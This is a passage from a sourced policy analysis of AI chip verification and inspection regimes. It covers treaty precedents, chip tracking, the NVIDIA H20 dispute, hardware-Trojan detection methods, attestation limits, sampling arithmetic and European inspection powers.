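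Countries can also leave activities that are hard to inspect out of a treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban negotiations. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The final treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where verification would have required intrusive visits. An AI treaty might similarly cover giant data centres and ignore small ones.

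### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A foreign inspector inside a leading AI data centre could be a spy. The developer's models may be worth billions, its customers keep confidential data there, and some of the work may be military. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for verification that is both visible and confidential, but it is hard to provide both.

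Nuclear inspections limit what inspectors can learn. Hosts escort the inspectors and examine their equipment. Under New START, soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count them but hid the details of their design. The draft treaty would similarly allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Hashes and power readings also reveal much less than code does.

Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential information. The agency was judging itself, and other inspectors have a worse record. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. A government with valuable AI secrets would remember that case. Baker's optimism is conditional on further research into secure and private ways to inspect chips.

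Some governments may prefer to race. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya, who supports the research, concedes that the possibility of verification alone probably won't change their minds. The case for developing the tools anyway is that leaders may become alarmed suddenly and will then have little time to develop them.

### Sites that nobody declares

Even excellent inspections of declared data centres would miss a secret one. Before 1991, for example, Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that IAEA inspectors visited. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Many countries later accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared activity.

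*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden sites is the first part to fail as the relevant clusters get smaller. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The draft treaty's limit is about 600 times smaller. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

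Public information also has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was not trying to find every site, and a government could find more by combining sales records, electricity data and interviews with technicians. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

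Supporters reply that following chips from the factory is easier than searching for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could track each new chip until it reaches a declared site. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of the treaty, and old chips would gradually become obsolete. Tracking deals well with future production, but it doesn't help with the millions of chips already sold.

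Intelligence services would probably have to provide many of the leads. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations, and in Iraq the IAEA was using special powers after the war. Security services might likewise be more useful for choosing which buildings to inspect for AI hardware than for carrying out the inspections.

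### When a state inspects its own data centres

Most of these difficulties come from assuming that a powerful state is cheating. A government that inspects companies on its own soil has an easier task. It can require operators by law to hand over customer records, contracts and electricity bills, and penalise them for lying. It does not need equipment that two rival powers both trust, and the secrets stay in the country. Power readings might be good enough to catch an ordinary cloud company, even if a foreign intelligence agency could fake them.

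Governments could start with the narrower problem of smuggled chips. Avellar suggests that export checks could test methods for later AI agreements. Avellar also compares site visits with video inspections, which are less thorough but intrude mainly during installation.

Domestic inspections would do little to reassure other countries, however, because a government might overlook violations by its own leading company or be running a secret project itself. Rival governments would want their own inspectors present, which could be awkward for Europe. Under the draft treaty, a European developer planning a training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre.

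## The case against new state inspections of AI hardware

Most opponents of new inspections accept that smugglers exist and that someone could tamper with a chip. They object that inspections could give officials access that attackers could exploit, reduce foreign customers' trust in the hardware, and leak companies' secrets. They also expect inspections to slow projects down or drive them abroad. Whether location checks are technically feasible is a separate argument.

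### Official access as a way in

In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which objected on security grounds to proposals for "kill switches" that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's consent. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who learned to operate the switch could turn off chips that also run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. A kill switch is a single point of failure, whereas good security has several layers so that one flaw is not enough to bring down a system.

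Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA promoted in 1993 and for which the government would have held spare keys. The example is imperfect because the chip's best-known flaw let users escape government surveillance rather than letting outsiders read their messages. Phone networks provide better evidence. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the official wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek exchanges and used it to tap around 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Twenty years later, Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps.

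Some critics of NVIDIA's position reply that locating a chip is very different from disabling it. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, planned rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. But the act concentrates on location. According to CSIS, the original bill ruled out features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process.

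But one could lead to the other. Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and a system would verify it before a chip could connect. Anyone who controlled or hacked that system could keep chips from working. One congressman's plan is far from becoming law, but it makes the fear of gradual expansion more reasonable.

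NVIDIA initially opposed monitoring without the customer's consent. Reber had no objection to optional monitoring software, and customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, the fleet monitoring service NVIDIA announced in December 2025. A year later the company made it compulsory for some foreign cloud providers, so consent now matters less. NVIDIA still maintains that neither it nor anyone else can disable a GPU remotely, according to a statement to Reuters quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

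Even a system that only locates chips produces information worth stealing. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warns in Tech Policy Press that tracking could reveal the location of sensitive sites. An attacker who obtained a complete register might learn which building has a defence ministry's accelerators. Critics cited by CSIS say a chip that "calls home" also gives attackers another connection to exploit.

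The security objection is much stronger against remote controls than against visits, because officials can count chips in a data centre without the chips needing any new function. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the Act allows on-site audits partly so that clusters with no internet connection can stay offline. An inspector's laptop could still carry malware, but the operator can reduce that risk by having its own staff connect the test equipment. Any central register of chips would also remain a target for attackers.

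### The H20 dispute

Opponents also argue that one country's controls make other countries distrust the hardware. Their main example is the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for China after the United States tightened its export restrictions in 2023. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the chip and submit supporting documents.

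CAC's public notice contains very little evidence. In the English text published in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), CAC refers to serious security issues but does not describe any. It cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chip-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. The notice has no test results and does not identify a flaw in the H20. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice, but even he spoke of what would follow "if" the chips really had back doors, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

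NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Reber's longer statement followed on 5 August. China's state-run People's Daily still called for "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, alleged that a hardware back door could shut the chips down remotely. It is hard to imagine what proof would have satisfied them, since no company can show from its own documents that a chip has no hidden function.

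A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company under the laws that CAC cited at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Pressure on customers mattered far more. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. NVIDIA sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 but about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, which it blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

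The United States then agreed to license the more powerful H200 for China. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s under import licences that it grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

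In its third quarter, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In early December, the US Congress was preparing to ban sales of newer, Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

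Tracking proposals do not fully explain the H20 dispute. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of chips in a single quarter when both governments allowed it, so they do not seem to have lost much trust in the hardware. Beijing also wants to build up its own chipmakers, which benefit from a security scare about an American rival. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that tracking deters buyers, and better evidence that a foreign government can use a tracking proposal to justify keeping a product out.

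An earlier Chinese case involved an actual security review and did more damage. CAC opened a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products but published no technical details. Micron warned that it could lose about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong. The 13 ministries in China's review system include the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. If a European security service inspected American chips in secret and a ban followed, Washington might reasonably suspect protectionism too.

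Allies can also lose trust in each other. CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because the US controls the embedded software, though cost was another reason. In 2020 the EU's top court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Foreign customers could make the same complaint about a European cloud if a security service were free to open its servers.

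A government can answer much of this by publishing its findings and letting companies appeal. Britain published its reports on Huawei's engineering faults, so anyone could see why the government was worried, and Huawei knew what to fix. Such an inspection might increase foreign customers' confidence in the equipment. But publication doesn't work when the reason for a ban is secret intelligence, the kind of evidence a security service is most likely to contribute.

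### What inspectors could learn and keep

How much an inspector learns depends heavily on the type of check:

| Check | What it could expose | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The size and layout of the cluster | Escorts and a secret register |
| Testing a new device | The manufacturer's firmware and design | A sealed test room that no files can leave |
| Reading firmware on a working server | Network settings and administrators' credentials | The operator's staff extract only the firmware |
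| Checking what the chips compute | Code, customer data and model files | Power readings or hashes instead of the files |

A new server has no customer data or trained model on it, so inspectors who check it for tampering before installation can avoid the most valuable secrets. Inspections of a running cluster lack that safeguard. Theft of a model file is especially serious because the thief can use the model without paying to train it, and the developer still has its own copy and may never notice.

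The greater worry is that a security service might use its access to install hardware Trojans, which the inspections are supposed to find. According to a 2010 NSA document that Edward Snowden leaked, the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, hid surveillance devices inside and sent it on. Opponents can point out that a state inspection would give a security service the same opportunity without having to intercept anything.

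Security services also have a reason to keep flaws secret, because they can use unpatched ones for spying. The NSA knew about a serious weakness in Microsoft Windows for years before it warned the company. By then someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A flaw in the firmware of NVIDIA's accelerators would be at least as tempting, because so many governments and companies use them.

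The EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would count it against a country if companies there had to report unexploited vulnerabilities to the state. If a European security service collected unpatched flaws during inspections and could keep them for its own use, China could make a similar accusation against Europe.

There are good ways to reduce these risks. A civilian cyber agency could carry out the inspections. France keeps ANSSI separate from its intelligence services, while Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ. The law could require inspectors to report every flaw to the manufacturer and prohibit any other use of what they learn. Inspectors could have security clearance, work only in the operator's presence, and leave their notes and storage devices in the building. An independent body could audit their records.

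The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules for inspections that one country demands of another. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. Countries have avoided demanding these inspections, so the rules are largely untested, but governments with important industrial secrets did accept them.

Clearance shows that an inspector is probably loyal to the state, so it does little to reassure a company that fears the state itself. Oversight bodies usually examine records afterwards, and an agency that secretly copied a model would be unlikely to record it. The objection therefore remains strong against letting a security service inspect a running cluster, but is much weaker against letting a civilian agency test a sample of new servers.

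### Delay and relocation

AI hardware loses value quickly, so a delay is expensive even if the inspectors find nothing. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 of these chips would cost about $310 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for 60 days costs about $10 million, or 3% of the purchase price. A developer racing to release a model before its competitors would probably estimate a much higher cost.

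Few inspections would need to keep a whole cluster idle. Officials could test a random sample of servers while builders install the rest, and a legal deadline could limit the wait, as in Italy's system. Mutual recognition between member states could spare companies from similar tests in several countries. Electricity shortages are often a bigger obstacle than inspections. In Dublin, a lack of grid capacity largely stopped new data centres from connecting for several years.

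The claim that inspections would drive investment out of Europe is harder to assess. Italy's pre-purchase tests are the closest precedent, but Italy has no separate category for AI servers, so its investment figures are weak evidence of how AI developers would react. CSIS warns that chip controls could push customers towards suppliers outside the United States, but this is a forecast, and it concerns functions inside chips more than site visits.

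The clusters that inspectors most want to see may be the easiest to move out of the EU. A cloud provider that serves European hospitals or ministries often has to keep its equipment nearby for legal or technical reasons, but the computers used to train a model don't need to be near its users. A developer could therefore build its training cluster in Norway or the Gulf and sell the finished model in the EU. People in the EU would still use the model, but their governments would have no right to inspect the hardware used to train it.

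Opponents prefer other remedies. Hoefer wants better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers, because tracking burdens honest companies while smugglers evade it. CSIS recommends voluntary verification, with faster access to American technology for companies that take part.

NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, show the value and limits of voluntary checks. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA stopped selling Megaspeed chips in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let NVIDIA examine "some of the boxes". He still did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". NVIDIA could stop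 selling Megaspeed chips, but an official with a legal right to inspect could have insisted on seeing inside the boxes.

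## Can an inspection find a tampered chip?

An official who looks inside the hardware can count the accelerators but will not see whether someone has altered one. Supporters of laboratory testing and supporters of supplier vetting disagree about whether a good enough inspection could detect tampering.

Whether an inspection can find tampering depends partly on where it is. An attacker could add a part to a server's circuit board, replace the server's firmware or change the circuits inside a chip. The owner can reinstall clean firmware but has no way to repair a chip's circuits, so altered circuits are the hardest to deal with.

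### Paperwork and serial numbers

The cheapest check is to compare the devices' serial numbers with the maker's shipping records and ask for a bill of materials, which lists the parts or software in a product. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the NSA wants organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors and to require such lists for software and AI. Inspectors can check every device this way without damaging any.

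Inspectors can use records to find stolen goods, invented serial numbers and undeclared subcontractors. Records are almost no help in detecting a genuine device that was altered in the factory or in transit, because its serial number still matches its paperwork. A bill of materials lists what the maker believes is in the product, and the maker may not know about the change.

### Circuit boards and the Supermicro story

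Inspectors can also photograph a circuit board and compare it with the maker's drawings. X-rays show the solder joints underneath the chips and any parts buried between the board's layers. Neither check damages the board, and an extra component is easier to find because it is fairly large.

The most famous allegation of hardware tampering concerns an extra component of this kind. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker. According to the data-centre publication DCD, the article claimed that Amazon discovered the chips when it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, and that Apple later found one too. Fortune (2018) reported that, according to Bloomberg, 17 people had confirmed the manipulation, including government officials and company insiders.

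Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the Bloomberg Businessweek story "100 percent a lie". AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* denies that Amazon ever found modified hardware or malicious chips in Elemental's systems. The US Department of Homeland Security disputed the story, and the NSA said the story left it "befuddled". In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type in the story, and had found no malicious hardware.

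A second Bloomberg investigation, published in February 2021, alleged that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending data to China because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards. Supermicro (2021) rejected this as well, and quoted the NSA as saying it "cannot confirm" the incident. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) described the original story as widely disputed.

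Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The companies denying the allegation have a lot to lose, and Supermicro paid for its own investigation, but Bloomberg relies on witnesses for a claim about a physical object, so the allegation remains unproven. Supermicro still moved manufacturing out of China to reassure its customers. An independent laboratory could have done much to settle the matter by comparing a suspect board with the original drawings.

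Looking inside a chip is much harder. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) explains that X-ray images detailed enough to check a chip's circuits have so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. An ordinary X-ray machine can show that a package contains an unexpected extra die, but not that a few transistors are wrong. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact, but its resolution is limited.

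### Remote attestation

To check firmware, an inspector has to get evidence from the device itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how remote attestation works on NVIDIA's H100, much of which the company has not documented:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
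3. The inspector's software collects a chain of five certificates that links the signing key to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been withdrawn.
4. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The software compares these hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values, known as "golden measurements". Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

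This check catches counterfeits, which lack a valid key, and firmware that NVIDIA has not approved. It does not damage the chip, so an operator can run it on every GPU and repeat it after each update. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the same reliance on NVIDIA in the next generation of GPUs, where the signed evidence also traces back to the company's own root certificate.

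However, attestation does not examine the chip's circuits. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about AI models, assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy. A chip with altered circuits, a genuine key and approved firmware could pass. A GPU with harmful firmware could also pass if NVIDIA had approved that firmware. The server's baseboard management controller needs a separate check because the GPU's report covers only the GPU.

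Outsiders also have trouble judging the system that produces the report. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100 in its protected mode, and 1,042 of them still returned data. NVIDIA has not published a full explanation of what these registers do. This isn't evidence of a back door, but it means an inspector would have to take a lot on trust.

A determined attacker may be able to forge the reports. *Attestable Audit* (2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current secure computing platforms with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the DDR5 memory used by the server's CPU. The GPU's memory is inside the GPU's own package, but the protected mode combines reports from both processors, so a forged CPU report would undermine the result. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party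 host the machines in its own scheme, so that nobody with a motive to cheat has physical access to them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-funded state. Baker expects that checking the integrity of any verification mechanism built into a chip would require inspections. Attestation can therefore make an inspection much more productive, but does not replace it.

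### Electrical and power tests

Engineers can also run a functional test, in which they switch a chip on, feed it inputs and check the outputs. This finds faults that affect ordinary operation, but it can miss a Trojan that stays dormant until a rare condition occurs. If a Trojan activated only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find that number.

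Power measurements can reveal added circuits even when inspectors haven't found the right input, because those circuits can draw current while idle. But untampered chips also differ slightly in the current they draw, and this variation can hide a small Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical and power tests because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but say that they give only limited assurance against this kind of tampering.

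A power test also needs measurements from chips that are definitely clean. One way to get them is to measure a batch, then take several of those chips apart to check their circuits.

### Taking the chip apart

The best public test of this destructive method is a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. A red team made secret changes, and a blue team tried to find them.

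The researchers used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing generations. Smaller numbers mean newer technology with finer features. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the researchers also had the design files. Moos could not alter finished chips, so he altered the files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This created the same kind of mismatch between the chips and their design files that a dishonest factory would.

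Each file had ten changes to its cells, the small standard blocks that carry out logical operations. Four changes made the chip appear to have an added cell where the file showed only filler, and six made it appear to have the wrong cell. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

The blue team did not know where to look. It milled and etched away the silicon from the underside of each chip, destroying the chip, and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures with the design file. To find added cells, the software searched the filler areas for vias, the tiny vertical connections that working cells contain. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's picture with a reference picture for that cell type.

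| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

Overall, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 cells. The three changes it missed were all among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust caused more trouble at that size, because a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. Puschner expressed "cautious optimism", and the team expected a clean room, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office collaborated on the research, so at least one European police authority has some experience with the method.

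Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026. They compared the positions of the vias in each cell, using 50 examples of each cell type to average out noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells and cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. At 65 nm, though, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright spots as vias. The researchers used a published dataset, so a blind test on new chips would be stronger evidence.

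They are less hopeful than Puschner about better microscopes. In all four generations, they found cells that perform different functions but look identical or almost identical in the pictures. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs that their method could not tell apart. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not help. More specialised microscopy that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of these cells, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive.

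Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer chip generations, although they tested only one 28 nm process. Designers can avoid the confusing cells with very little effect on size or speed, but an inspector has to work with whatever cells are in the finished chip.

### The gap between these chips and an AI accelerator

The blue team examined less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, whose manufacturing process dates from around 2011. NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area the team examined. At the same speed, photographing one layer of an H100 would take roughly three and a half years.

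The H100's features are also much finer, so inspectors would need sharper images. At one nanometre per pixel and two microseconds per pixel, a single-beam microscope would need more than 50 years. A 91-beam microscope could in theory do it in about seven months, and a laboratory could buy several. A rich state could therefore conceivably do this work, but it would take far too long to be a routine check before a data centre opens.

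Someone would also have to investigate the false alarms. At the 28 nm rate, the original method would produce about 230,000 false alarms for replaced cells on a chip with a billion cells, and the newer method about 60,000. An inspector could save time by examining only the most sensitive areas, such as the processor that signs attestation reports, but might miss a Trojan elsewhere.

Some research covers more modern chips, but it concerns prevention. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition using 7 nm technology, in which four teams with 23 chip designers tried to strengthen chip layouts before manufacturing. Three experts then attacked the layouts and found exploitable weaknesses in even the best ones. Careful design reduces the opportunities for tampering, but the buyer still has a reason to check the finished chip.

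### Why the inspector needs a trusted reference

Even with a perfect image of an accelerator, an inspector would not know which of its billions of transistors should not be there. The blue team could recognise a wrong cell only because it could compare the chip with the design file. Attestation similarly relies on NVIDIA's list of approved firmware, and a board inspection relies on the manufacturer's drawings.

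Without a trusted reference, inspectors can compare several chips with each other. This reveals one that differs from the rest, but fails if all of them have the same alteration. Inspectors can also try to work out the design from pictures of the chip, using software that identifies repeated patterns as cells. This reverse engineering takes a great deal of skilled labour even for small chips, and someone still has to decide whether an unfamiliar circuit is malicious or just unusual.

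A government would have to negotiate to get the reference. NVIDIA's design files are among its most valuable secrets, and the detailed layouts of the standard cells normally belong to the manufacturer, so the government might need help from TSMC as well. The inspectors would then have to confirm that they had the file for the exact version of the chip they were examining. Britain's Huawei laboratory struggled for years with the equivalent problem in software.

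Even a match with the right design file shows only that the factory built what the designer ordered. The chip would also match if the designer, a dishonest employee or the supplier of a ready-made circuit block had put a back door into the design. Puschner and Dorschel both assume that the original design is clean and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport.

With NVIDIA's help, a European laboratory could therefore use the company's design files to check whether TSMC had altered a chip, but not to check whether NVIDIA had tampered with the design. That would require analysing the design itself, which takes much more of NVIDIA's confidential material, and it is difficult to prove that a design contains nothing malicious. This supports the case for vetting suppliers, since comparing a chip with its design files means little unless the buyer trusts the designer. Supporters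 of testing can reply that a trustworthy designer does not protect the buyer from tampering by someone else at the factory.

### How many chips to test

Inspectors can run attestation on every GPU, but they can take apart only a sample, and nobody can install those chips afterwards. The size of the sample depends on how many chips someone has altered and how good the test is. If *p* is the share of altered chips and *d* is the probability that the test recognises an altered chip, the number of random samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

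*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p* × *d*), rounded up

If one chip in 100 is altered and the test is perfect, inspectors must test 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered chip. If the test recognises only half of the altered chips, they must test 598. The test destroys each chip, so at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, inspectors would destroy about $9 million worth of chips in the first case and $19 million in the second, excluding the cost of microscope time.

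The figure of 598 assumes that the test misses altered chips at random. If the test misses them because the wrong cell looks exactly like the right one, it will fail every time, and a larger sample won't help. Supermicro's letter about its "representative sample" gave neither the number of boards tested nor the detection rate of the tests, so readers cannot calculate how much reassurance it offers.

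Sampling is most useful against large-scale tampering. Factories print a chip's circuits using master patterns called masks, and an altered mask would affect every chip made with it. Months of work on a single accelerator might be justified because one thorough examination could expose the whole batch. A factory that expected such an examination would also be taking a big risk by altering a mask.

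Random destructive testing is nearly useless against a targeted attack, such as tampering with one server on its way to a particular ministry. If one chip in a shipment of 100,000 has been altered, a random sample of 299 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to test 95,000 chips, destroying almost the entire shipment. They would be more likely to find the chip if they had intelligence about which crate to open.

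## What national security services and regulators may already inspect

European states generally split this work between security services and regulators. Security services gather intelligence, vet people and advise ministers, mostly in secret, so the target of an intelligence operation may never learn that it happened. An intelligence officer may know which crate contains a tampered server but have no legal right to open it. Regulators enforce particular laws, which let them enter business premises, demand documents and penalise companies that refuse. Companies can challenge a regulator's decision in court.

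### Belgium's State Security

Belgium's civilian security service, State Security (VSSE), already watches the AI and chip industries. VSSE's *Intelligence Report 2025* (2026) lists both among the technologies in which China wants to lead, and warns that China seeks Belgian know-how through investments, recruitment and hacking. But VSSE mostly studies who is behind a cyberattack and why, rather than how the attack works. The military intelligence service, GISS, leads cyber investigations.

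VSSE's most open power is vetting. Since 2024, VSSE has included the National Security Authority, which oversees the protection of classified information. A company that wants classified contracts needs a security clearance, so it must accept background checks on its staff and checks on the rooms and computers that will hold classified information. An AI developer with no classified work can avoid these checks.

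The Belgian intelligence act of 1998 divides VSSE's methods of investigation into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Asking a company for information, entering places open to the public | VSSE itself |
| Specific | Obtaining phone records | The head of VSSE, after notifying a commission of three magistrates |
| Exceptional | Secretly entering private premises, hacking a computer, intercepting messages | The head of VSSE, with the commission's prior agreement |

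None of these is a power of inspection, so VSSE officers cannot demand to examine the accelerators in a Brussels data centre. They can ask, but the company can normally refuse. If they suspect a serious threat such as espionage, they can seek permission to enter the site secretly or break into its computers. A separate committee that reports to parliament can stop an operation it finds unlawful.

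A secret search is also a poor way to check hardware. The officers cannot ask the operator's engineers to run remote attestation or supply a list of approved firmware. If they did find something, VSSE could hardly publish the finding without revealing how its officers got in.

VSSE passes on cases that need open enforcement. For example, it tracks companies that evade sanctions on Russia but refers them to customs or the public prosecutor. It could refer a suspicion about a server to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the country's main NIS2 authority, whose inspectors do have a right to visit companies.

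Belgium is revising the 1998 act. Justice minister Annelies Verlinden writes in the VSSE report that the service should be able to act against threats as well as detect them. That could mean more power to disrupt spying operations, which is very different from a right to make routine visits to companies that nobody suspects.

### Screening foreign investors

Security services have more influence over who may own an AI company. Since July 2023, investors from outside the EU have had to notify Belgium's Interfederal Screening Commission before they take large stakes in companies that work on sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors. VSSE and GISS assess the security risk. Ministers then decide whether to allow the deal, and can attach conditions.

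The Netherlands has had a similar law since 2023, but it left out AI. The Next Web's *The Netherlands is screening foreign investment in AI companies from January* reports that the government will add AI and five other technologies on 1 January 2027, subject to review by parliament. Foreign investors who want a significant stake in a Dutch AI company will then need government approval. The economic affairs ministry expects the change to affect hundreds of companies.

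The Dutch government has also used such powers against a company from an allied country. In 2026 it stopped Kyndryl, an American firm, from buying Solvinity, a cloud provider that handles sensitive data about Dutch citizens. This precedent is more relevant to Europe's AI clusters than another case about Huawei, because most of their suppliers are American.

Investment screening applies only when ownership changes, so it does not cover a data centre's purchase of servers. The Belgian and Dutch systems also generally exclude foreign companies that build a new site instead of buying an existing business. Reviewers look at shareholders, financing and links to governments, so they have little reason to open a machine. However, a government could approve a takeover on condition that the buyer accepts regular security audits, which would give officials new access.

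### Germany's product tests and component bans

Under section 14 of the BSI Act, Germany's civilian cyber agency, the BSI, may examine IT products and systems that are on the market or intended for the market, a power that VSSE lacks. The current section numbers date from the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025), which put NIS2 into effect in Germany in December 2025.

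The BSI can examine a product without a complaint or the maker's consent. For example, it could buy an NVIDIA accelerator from a distributor and start testing it. It may use outside experts unless this conflicts with the maker's legitimate interests, and it may demand all necessary information from the maker, including technical details. A maker that ignores the demand risks a fine, and the BSI can name it publicly.

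This could help with the lack of a trusted reference, the main obstacle to finding a hardware Trojan. The BSI could ask NVIDIA for firmware measurements and design documents. It is much less clear that "necessary" information includes a chip's full layout, and an American company might prefer a fine and some bad publicity to handing it over.

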